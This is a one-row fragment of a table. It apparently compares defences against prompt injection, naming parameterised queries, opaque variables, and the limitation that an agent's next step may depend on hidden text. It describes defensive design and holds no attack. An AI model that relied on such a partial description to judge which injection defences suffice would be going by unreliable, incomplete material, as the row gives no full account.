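| Parameterised queries | Opaque variables | The next step may depend on the hidden text |
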